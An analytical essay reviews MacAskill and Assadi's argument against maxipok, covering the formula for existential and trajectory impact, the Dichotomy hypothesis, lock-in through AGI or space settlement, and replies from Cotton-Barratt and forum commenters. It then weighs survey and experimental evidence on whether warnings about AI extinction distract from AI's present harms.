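MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if someone does x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline.

If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. The difference between these products has two parts:

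overall impact = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The part (Px − Pb) × Kb is the action's existential impact, the value of changing the chance of catastrophe. The part Px × (Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, the value of changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Neither part includes the value of making a catastrophe less terrible, an omission that would matter to someone worried about s-risks.

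Preventing a catastrophe can conflict with improving the future in other ways. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, with a 1 per cent chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times.

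| | Chance of avoiding extinction | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Anyone following maxipok would still have to support the government.

The conclusion of the example depends on how long each effect lasts. If the terrorist threat continued at 1 per cent a century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving six centuries without one would be about 94 per cent, so accepting the 5 per cent loss would be the better choice. Accepting the loss would also be better if the authoritarian control ended after a thousand years and people had a billion years ahead of them, since the loss would affect only a millionth of the future.

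The formula also implies that, as with the plague and the war, an equal improvement does more good on whichever factor is lower. Work on trajectories is therefore more valuable, point for point, when the value of a future without catastrophe is lower than the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but would then achieve only half of the best possible value. Raising the chance by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the best possible value. Raising the value from 50 to 51 per cent gains 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, nearly twice as much. These figures don't show which point would be easier to gain.

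### Why Dichotomy would justify concentrating on catastrophe

Maxipok would be good advice if nobody could change the value of a surviving civilisation by much. Bostrom suggested something like this when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this idea Dichotomy. On this view, the values of possible futures cluster near zero or near some high value, with hardly any in between, and no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

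Under Dichotomy, the main way to do good is to make the high cluster more likely, provided that people can change the probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters.

The clusters would have to be very narrow for differences within them not to matter. If the best available safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it gains about a thousandth of the gap between the clusters. A reform that makes every surviving future a thousandth better does almost as much good. Two futures can therefore look almost equally good even though securing the better one would do about as much good as realistic work on existential risk.

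Dichotomy also seems false at first sight. If a dictator gained permanent control of the world, the result could apparently range from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously.

### Whether good societies converge

Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually become an excellent one. Bostrom has suggested that many such civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent.

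They reply that survival does not guarantee moral improvement. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it to keep their goals from changing. Without a dictator, people could still make moral mistakes, put their own interests first, or find that earlier decisions prevented them from acting on better values.

A more detailed argument for convergence is that rich people run out of useful things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone gets 100 ln x of satisfaction from spending x units on herself and y from spending y units on moral causes. Another unit spent on herself adds about 100/x, while another unit spent on moral causes always adds 1, so she does best to spend the first 100 units on herself and the rest on moral causes. She would give away half of 200 units, but 99.99 per cent of a million. If future people are extremely rich and most of them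 care even slightly about morality, most of the world's resources might go to moral causes.

But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Competition can also use up any amount of resources, because a thousand people who each want to be the richest in the world can't all succeed, however much wealth there is. And money for moral causes does good only if the causes are good. MacAskill and Assadi mention people who would spend vast fortunes on temples to their favourite god.

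A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who posts as simon thinks people could converge even if they started with different moral views. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, could pool their evidence and arrive at similar beliefs. He grants that this wouldn't happen between someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows, because they don't disagree about any fact. His argument therefore works only if most people with power want to do whatever is right and are open-minded about what that is. It also gives more reason to expect agreement than to expect the agreed view to be correct, so everyone might converge on the same mistake.

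### Whether value has an upper bound

Dichotomy could also be true because an almost perfect future is easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of 100 billion happy, free people with little conflict or suffering and a restored natural environment. Intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this one for a 0.1 per cent chance of the better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction. One explanation is that value has an upper bound, so that further happy lives eventually add almost nothing. An upper bound would also avoid fanaticism, because no outcome could be good enough to justify a serious sacrifice for a tiny chance of achieving it.

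However, the rate at which value approaches its bound has to lie in a fairly narrow range. Suppose the value of history is 1 − e^(−n/s), where n is the number of happy lives ever lived and s sets how quickly value approaches its maximum of 1. If s is a trillion, a history with five trillion happy lives achieves 99.3 per cent of the maximum, and most long futures are about equally good. But if s is a billion and the roughly 100 billion lives already lived were happy, history came very close to the maximum long ago, and preventing extinction would add little. If s is 10^25, even the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate would achieve only a billionth of the maximum, so larger futures would still be much better than smaller ones.

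MacAskill and Assadi raise two further problems for the view that the total value of the universe is bounded. First, the right choice today would depend on how good life was in ancient societies, or is on distant planets, which seems absurd. Second, if the universe already contains a great deal of life, anything people on Earth do changes the total only slightly. A curve that flattens out is almost straight over a small range, so someone who believes in the bound should choose much as if there were none.

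The most serious problem concerns suffering. If a world of vast suffering became ten times as large, it would seem to be about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no matching lower bound. Bad futures would then not cluster together, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could be extremely valuable.

This asymmetry could make survival undesirable. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If a pleasant society around one star is close to the upper bound, a future that used all those systems to create suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that future a probability above 1 in 10^22 would have to conclude, contrary to maxipok, that extinction was better in expectation.

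simon doubts that the future could contain huge numbers of lives not worth living, because people whose lives were that bad could end them. He makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. But farmed animals can't end their lives when they suffer, and future beings might be just as powerless. A small chance of this is enough for the objection to the upper bound.

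### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Dichotomy might still be true if a few uses of resources were enormously better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that filled space with valorium would achieve almost all the possible value, while one that did something else might achieve less than a thousandth of it.

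This idea should be judged by comparing the best uses of matter with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't support the idea, because people don't arrange matter at random. Almost every possible arrangement of steel and glass fails to be a working car, but General Motors still makes working cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand. Perceptions of light, sound and weight also grow roughly with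 the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that large increases in resources might bring only small increases in feeling.

MacAskill and Assadi ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that were neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the ten years values the best possible experience at no more than about 1,200 times the best she has known. But people may be poor judges of experiences they can't imagine. Humans didn't evolve to feel the greatest possible joy, so other beings might be capable of far more. MacAskill and Assadi consider the question open.

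### Divided resources

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose the groups that produce it hold 30 per cent of all resources and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future achieves about 30 per cent of the best possible value, and increasing those groups' share to 31 per cent raises this to about 31 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the value of the future could therefore lie anywhere between the two clusters. Individuals could also divide their resources between valuable and worthless uses.

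simon replies that dividing resources finely enough would support Dichotomy. Suppose each of 10,000 territories independently has an even chance of achieving everything or nothing. The average will almost certainly be close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Nearly all futures in which people survive until the division would then be about equally good, and preventing extinction before it would matter most. He concedes that this doesn't apply if there are only a few groups.

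His reply is sound if the territories' prospects are independent and nobody can improve the odds they share. But people might be able to improve those odds before the territories separate, for example by changing the values settlers take with them. If each territory's chance of success rose from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected share of successful territories would rise by one percentage point, however many there were. Having many territories makes luck less important, but an early decision that affects all of them still matters.

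### Uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that nobody should be confident in Dichotomy, because it depends on difficult questions about morality and the future. If one theory puts all likely futures in two clusters and another spreads them out, a person who gives some weight to both should expect a distribution with some futures in the middle.

Supporters of Dichotomy could answer that more is at stake if it is true, so it should dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi think this leads to fanaticism. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to the view that the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, 9 per cent to the view that it is a thousand times as good, and 0.9 per cent to the view that it is 100,000 times as good. Multiplying each credence by its factor gives 9, 90 and 900. The least likely view has the most influence, and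 a still more extreme view could have even more, so the calculation would never settle on an answer.

Someone who is 80 per cent confident of Dichotomy might value work on trajectories, such as reforming institutions, at only a fifth of what it would be worth if Dichotomy were certainly false. That could still be enough to justify working on such reform if few people were doing so and many were already working on existential risk.

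### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Another defence of maxipok is that wars, dictatorships and changes in values eventually fade, while extinction is permanent. If so, any difference an institution makes today would be negligible over a billion years.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that maxipok, as Bostrom stated it, would not follow if only extinction had permanent effects. People should then maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives, and a civilisation of AI systems that had taken over from humans would count. Preventing such a takeover would therefore lose its priority, although AI takeover is the largest risk on Ord's list.

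In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life that began on Earth from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1 per cent. He thinks that even if humans died out, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50 per cent, but conceded that the chance is lower for an event whose effects people could predict. These are one person's guesses, and they don't show how much anybody could influence such an event.

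MacAskill and Assadi use "lock-in" to mean civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. One is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A government could task such a system with enforcing a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to check that its goals had not changed.

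The other is through the settlement of space. A group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could use clouds of dust as a shield or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first groups to arrive might keep their territory indefinitely, along with their values and systems of government.

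Even before either technology exists, people can influence what it will make permanent. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can hold power for only ten years but uses that time to find a way to hold it for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictatorship could become permanent.

simon doubts that even AI systems would stay the same forever. New evidence could change how they pursued their goals, and the meanings of the concepts in which people had stated those goals could gradually shift. Systems that sometimes act at random could also escape a fixed arrangement by chance.

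His doubts matter because even a small chance of escape adds up over time. A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each century would last about 100,000 years on average, which is a ten-thousandth of a billion-year future. A 5 per cent loss over that period would be only 0.000005 of the total, far less than the 0.01 gained by avoiding extinction in the world-government example. Lock-in has to be almost perfect to matter as much as extinction over such a long future, just as the time of perils hypothesis requires humanity to become almost perfectly safe.

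But the effects need to last only as long as civilisation does. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, people could expect about five more centuries, and a dictatorship lasting that long could spoil most of what remained. A change short of extinction can more easily affect nearly all of the future when that future is short.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose widening the focus from existential risk alone to what they call grand challenges. These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Examples include deciding what rights digital beings should have, who may claim resources in space, and which institutions should be in place when AGI arrives.

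The threshold excludes some existential risks. By Ord's guesses, removing all the risk from nuclear war over the next century would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly the threshold. Removing the risk from asteroids would raise it by only 0.0001 percentage points, far below the threshold, even though people know how to look for asteroids.

The threshold therefore measures the size of a problem, as EPA's rankings of environmental risks do, not the marginal benefit of working on it. Someone choosing between problems would also need to know whether one more person's work could affect the decision, and in which direction. One reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that people don't know whether slowing AI development or continuing it would be safer, so maxipok gives them little practical help. The difficulty is at least as great for someone trying to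 improve the values of a civilisation thousands of years from now.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest two general approaches. One is to postpone permanent decisions, for example by requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. The other is to improve those decisions, for example by preventing any single country or company from controlling AGI or by encouraging wide debate about values beforehand.

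The case for such work may be stronger because it is neglected. MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. He also asked attendees at a meeting about existential security to rank areas of work. Respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical of those present.

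In *Against Maxipok*, their summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi say that the wider category leaves the absolute value of preventing catastrophe unchanged but alters how it compares with the alternatives.

### Replies from defenders of maxipok

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who proposed logarithmic returns, objected in a comment to calling maxipok false. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he suggests that MacAskill and Assadi are really attacking "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone pursuing the impartial good should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle.

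The version they attack is indeed demanding. It requires that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. In their illustration, an action achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. One important exception is enough to refute this claim, but maxipok could still be a useful rule of thumb even if it had many exceptions. Cotton-Barratt adds that before abandoning maxipok he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and evidence that people who followed it would do more good.

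This reply successfully defends maxipok as a rule of thumb, since someone who tried to calculate trajectory impact directly might make so many mistakes that the simpler rule would work better. But it doesn't justify ranking every problem by its contribution to catastrophe. That ranking depends on a factual claim, that other work matters mainly through its effect on the chance of catastrophe, and this claim can be false even if a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be.

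Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker version of Dichotomy. He suspects that most permanent changes away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. A loss that large counts as an existential catastrophe, so preventing it is already part of reducing existential risk. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't.

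If Cotton-Barratt is right, much of the dispute is about what to call the work, since stopping a permanent dictatorship would be a priority either way. Greaves notes that writers disagree on exactly what makes an event an existential catastrophe, and a loss of half of humanity's potential could be a borderline case. But a 5 per cent loss is hard to call drastic, and widening the definition to include it would make maxipok true in the world-government case only by changing what the rule means. Cotton-Barratt's reply therefore works for large losses, but it is still unknown whether most permanent losses are large.

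Another commenter on the forum argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a strong practical objection to promoting one set of values, but a weaker one to postponing permanent decisions, since rivals who disagree about the future could all prefer to keep their options open. Some proposals for reducing existential risk, such as a strong world government, would also be divisive.

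MacAskill and Assadi's argument therefore succeeds against an exclusive focus on existential catastrophe, though maxipok can still serve as a rule of thumb. But the argument covers only work with lasting effects. *Past and future trajectory changes* defines a trajectory change as one that is "sticky". Writing fair rules for a permanent institution could qualify, but treating river blindness almost certainly would not, unless it happened to change something that lasted. The case for the doctor's work has to rest on the decades of sight she gives her patients.

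## Whether concern about one harm displaces concern about others

A charity that treats river blindness and one that campaigns against nuclear war both want publicity, donations and ministers' time, so each might resent the other's success even if it believes the other does valuable work.

In the debate about AI, this resentment has become an argument. Some people who study the harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers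 from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, that small present problems derailed work on extinction.

Someone who calls a concern a distraction is claiming that it takes attention from something else and that the attention would have done more good there. Surveys and budgets can provide evidence of the first claim, but they can't show which work deserves the attention. The two camps disagree about that largely because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

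Displacement also requires the two concerns to compete for something limited, which could be a person's capacity for worry, space in the media, legislators' time, or the supply of money and skilled workers. Even then, the effect on a particular problem may be tiny. Suppose a newspaper prints 500 stories a week, including 15 about AI, of which five are about biased systems. It then adds ten stories a week about the risk of extinction from AI. If it makes room by cutting all its other coverage in equal proportion, stories about bias fall from five a week to 4.9. If it still prints only 15 stories about AI and cuts only its other AI coverage, again in equal proportion, stories about bias fall to fewer than two.

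### How much people can worry

Psychologists use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much. The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources and therefore prefer to spread events over time. In their model these resources are renewable, which suggests that one worry might displace another only temporarily. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) applied the idea to public dangers, warning that making global warming more frightening might make people less concerned about other risks.

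Weber's main evidence is an experiment by Hansen and colleagues with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same decisions about crops in two scenarios, the second of which included an unfavourable climate forecast. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and the price of their harvest. In the second scenario they worried more about the weather but less about politics, although the political risk hadn't changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about the weather tended to worry less about politics, with correlations of about −0.5.

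The result fits a finite pool of worry, but it has other possible explanations. All four worries were about the same farm's income, and the forecast made weather a larger share of the risk to that income. A farmer who rated each risk relative to the others would have given politics a lower score without being any less worried about it.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a larger test, because it made a new danger prominent almost everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, asked 1,858 people in the UK the same questions about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. The fourth measure, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by an average of only 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked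 which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

Youth protests and the Australian wildfires also occurred between the two surveys, and might have raised concern about climate change enough to hide some displacement. Evensen and colleagues consider this possible, but found that people who had heard about these events changed their views of the danger no differently from people who hadn't. A more important limitation is that the questions were mostly about belief, and someone can still think climate change is serious while spending much less time worrying about it.

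In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys in the United States, Italy and China that asked about worry and attention separately. They found that as people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The associations for individuals were small. In the supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, each unit increase in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases went with a rise of 0.01 in worry about climate change and a fall of 0.01 in how much people thought about it. Worry about the economy, which the pandemic threatened, rose by 0.06.

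Other evidence suggests that concern about one harm can displace concern about another. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examines nearly 24 million Twitter posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. The posts expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage, natural disasters and the American election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and then weakened, as would be expected if people's capacity for worry is limited but can be replenished. But the posts show what people chose to write in public, and those still writing about climate change during a surge may have been unusual.

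A severe crisis may even increase other worries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were very or rather worried about suffering from bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those whom the war had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. But they had no survey from before the war, so people who worry a lot in general may have given high answers to both questions.

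These surveys are hard to reconcile with a strictly fixed pool of worry, in which any new worry must displace an equal amount of old worry. They don't rule out a weaker or temporary effect, which the farmers may have shown.

People could also do less about a problem while remaining just as worried about it. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which someone takes one step against a danger, feels less worried, and takes no further steps. In the Argentine study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to have signed up for crop insurance. This might be a bias, but these farmers may also need insurance less.

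### Experiments with headlines about AI

Climate change and COVID-19 are separate problems, whereas extinction and biased decisions are both possible effects of AI, so learning about one could make people more suspicious of the whole technology. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis for AI directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

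The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

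Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant the harm would be if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

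| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
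| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, and the only clear change in those ratings was an increase. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should have fallen.

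The exception is the second experiment, in which the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. People who have just read about extinction might reasonably consider job losses less serious by comparison. But the effect did not recur in the third and larger experiment. Calculating from that experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives a range of compatible effects from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So the headlines could have distracted people slightly, but probably not by much.

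Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Their figures only partly support this. Participants thought immediate harms more likely, which is unsurprising since some are already happening, but rated the impact of the two kinds about equally.

The article's title claims more than these results show. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Participants read five headlines, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years. They also did not have to choose between harms, since they could give every harm a ten. Someone might do that and still put extinction ahead of bias when asked to pick one charity or one law.

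The experiments also address only one side's accusation. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about present harms but did not test whether this made people less concerned about extinction, and the effect could differ in that direction.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) suggests why warnings about extinction might not displace other concerns. Its five studies included 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 per cent. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. They considered preventing extinction one of several important issues, and giving them reasons to rank it differently had little effect.

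The participants' threshold is a poor rule for dividing a budget, because neither percentage measures what another dollar would achieve. By Bostrom's valuation, extinction would deserve priority at a far lower probability. But the threshold does suggest that most of them can take extinction seriously without dropping everything else. The same participants said that preventing extinction deserved greatly increased resources, which would have to be taken from other uses.

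Experts' concerns are also widely spread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of the experts, while 23.5 per cent picked the centralisation of power and 22.1 per cent picked disinformation. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. The short period may have discouraged them from choosing extinction, and one survey can't show whether their concerns had changed.

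### Media coverage and public attention

Attention seems to be more limited than worry. Evensen and colleagues examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Extra tweets about covid would account for little of this fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 per cent of the total, so adding them to the usual number of tweets would have lowered the share for "climate" only to 0.143 per cent. However, lockdowns had stopped large climate marches, so people had less climate news to write about.

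News coverage followed a similar pattern. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, studied 82,000 articles and 17.6 million tweets alongside their surveys. When coverage of COVID-19 rose, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell, but coverage of the economy and unemployment rose. This is good evidence that a large new subject can displace unrelated ones from the media while increasing coverage of related ones.

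Coverage of extinction risk might therefore draw more attention to AI's present harms, as coverage of the pandemic drew more attention to the economy. The opposite is also plausible, because editors and readers take cues from one another about what matters, and a dramatic story can crowd out duller ones about the same technology. Some ethicists add that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate, because they are more comfortable discussing a distant catastrophe than the harm their products do now.

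Interest in AI's present harms seems to have grown after extinction from AI became a popular subject in the spring of 2023. That spring, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common afterward than before. Several prominent critics of present harms, including the linguist Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

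This rules out a collapse of interest in present harms. But ChatGPT had appeared only a few months earlier and made people curious about AI in general, so interest in bias might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show how much of the growth was due to ChatGPT.

### Legislators' time

Legislators have limited sitting days, so a bill on one subject can delay a bill on another. They also respond to voters. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after messages about climate alone. If warnings about extinction similarly reduced support for rules against biased software, they could displace legislation on bias even if people remained just as worried about it.

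Governments' actions in 2023 only partly support this fear. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

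At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise other harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if the other institutions do their part, but it left less time at the summit itself to discuss harms such as bias.

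None of this evidence measures how much time legislatures spent on each kind of harm. Introducing a bill takes very little legislative time, and an executive order takes none. A better test would count the hours committees spent on each subject and compare legislatures that heard many warnings about extinction with those that heard few.

Environmental policy has a longer history but does not provide clearer evidence. Over the past three decades, governments have paid increasing attention to climate change, whose worst effects lie in the future. Air pollution already contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths. That share has fallen in richer countries over the same period, so attention to climate change did not stop progress there. The share has not fallen in the poorest countries, and nobody can observe what would have happened in either group if climate change had received less attention.

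Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*, had argued that extinction was a distraction. He responded to Hoes and Gilardi's article by writing, "I was wrong about the distraction argument," though he had changed his view more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from the effect on groups that try to influence policy. He thought that events had not confirmed the fear about these groups either, because since the executive order, people campaigning about extinction and people campaigning about present harms had often helped each other, despite their general unwillingness to work together.

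Narayanan's statement carries some weight because he was giving up a position he had defended in public, but it is still one person's reading of American politics. Another commentator, who worries about extinction, believes that campaigns about present harms have given the word "safety" a bad name among American officials and so damaged efforts to prevent extinction. Such damage by association could happen even if legislators had unlimited time.

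*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the distraction hypothesis as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against displacement in individuals' opinions, but not as settling whether displacement occurs in political agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

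### Money and skilled workers

Money and labour are the clearest examples of a limited supply, because nobody can spend the same dollar or the same hour twice. Any grant to prevent extinction therefore displaces some other use of the money. What it displaces is hard to determine, and depends on whether work on extinction and work on other problems draw on the same resources. Research on extinction and research on bias may not compete for money if a donor who cares only about the distant future funds the first and a foundation devoted to social justice funds the second, because neither may ever have considered paying for the other.

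Grants from 2023 are consistent with the view that concern about extinction from AI has not displaced concern about its present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after talk about extinction surged, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on such harms, but did not say over how many years.

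These organisations evidently kept their main funders. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before the spring. The figures are evidence against an immediate loss of funding, but they cover only a few recipients in one year, so they do not show what happened to funding across the field or in later years.

Another version of the distraction argument holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment and so takes attention from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused much of the concern about extinction. It adds that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms, since companies have reason to care about harms that damage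 their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives could distract people from these harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

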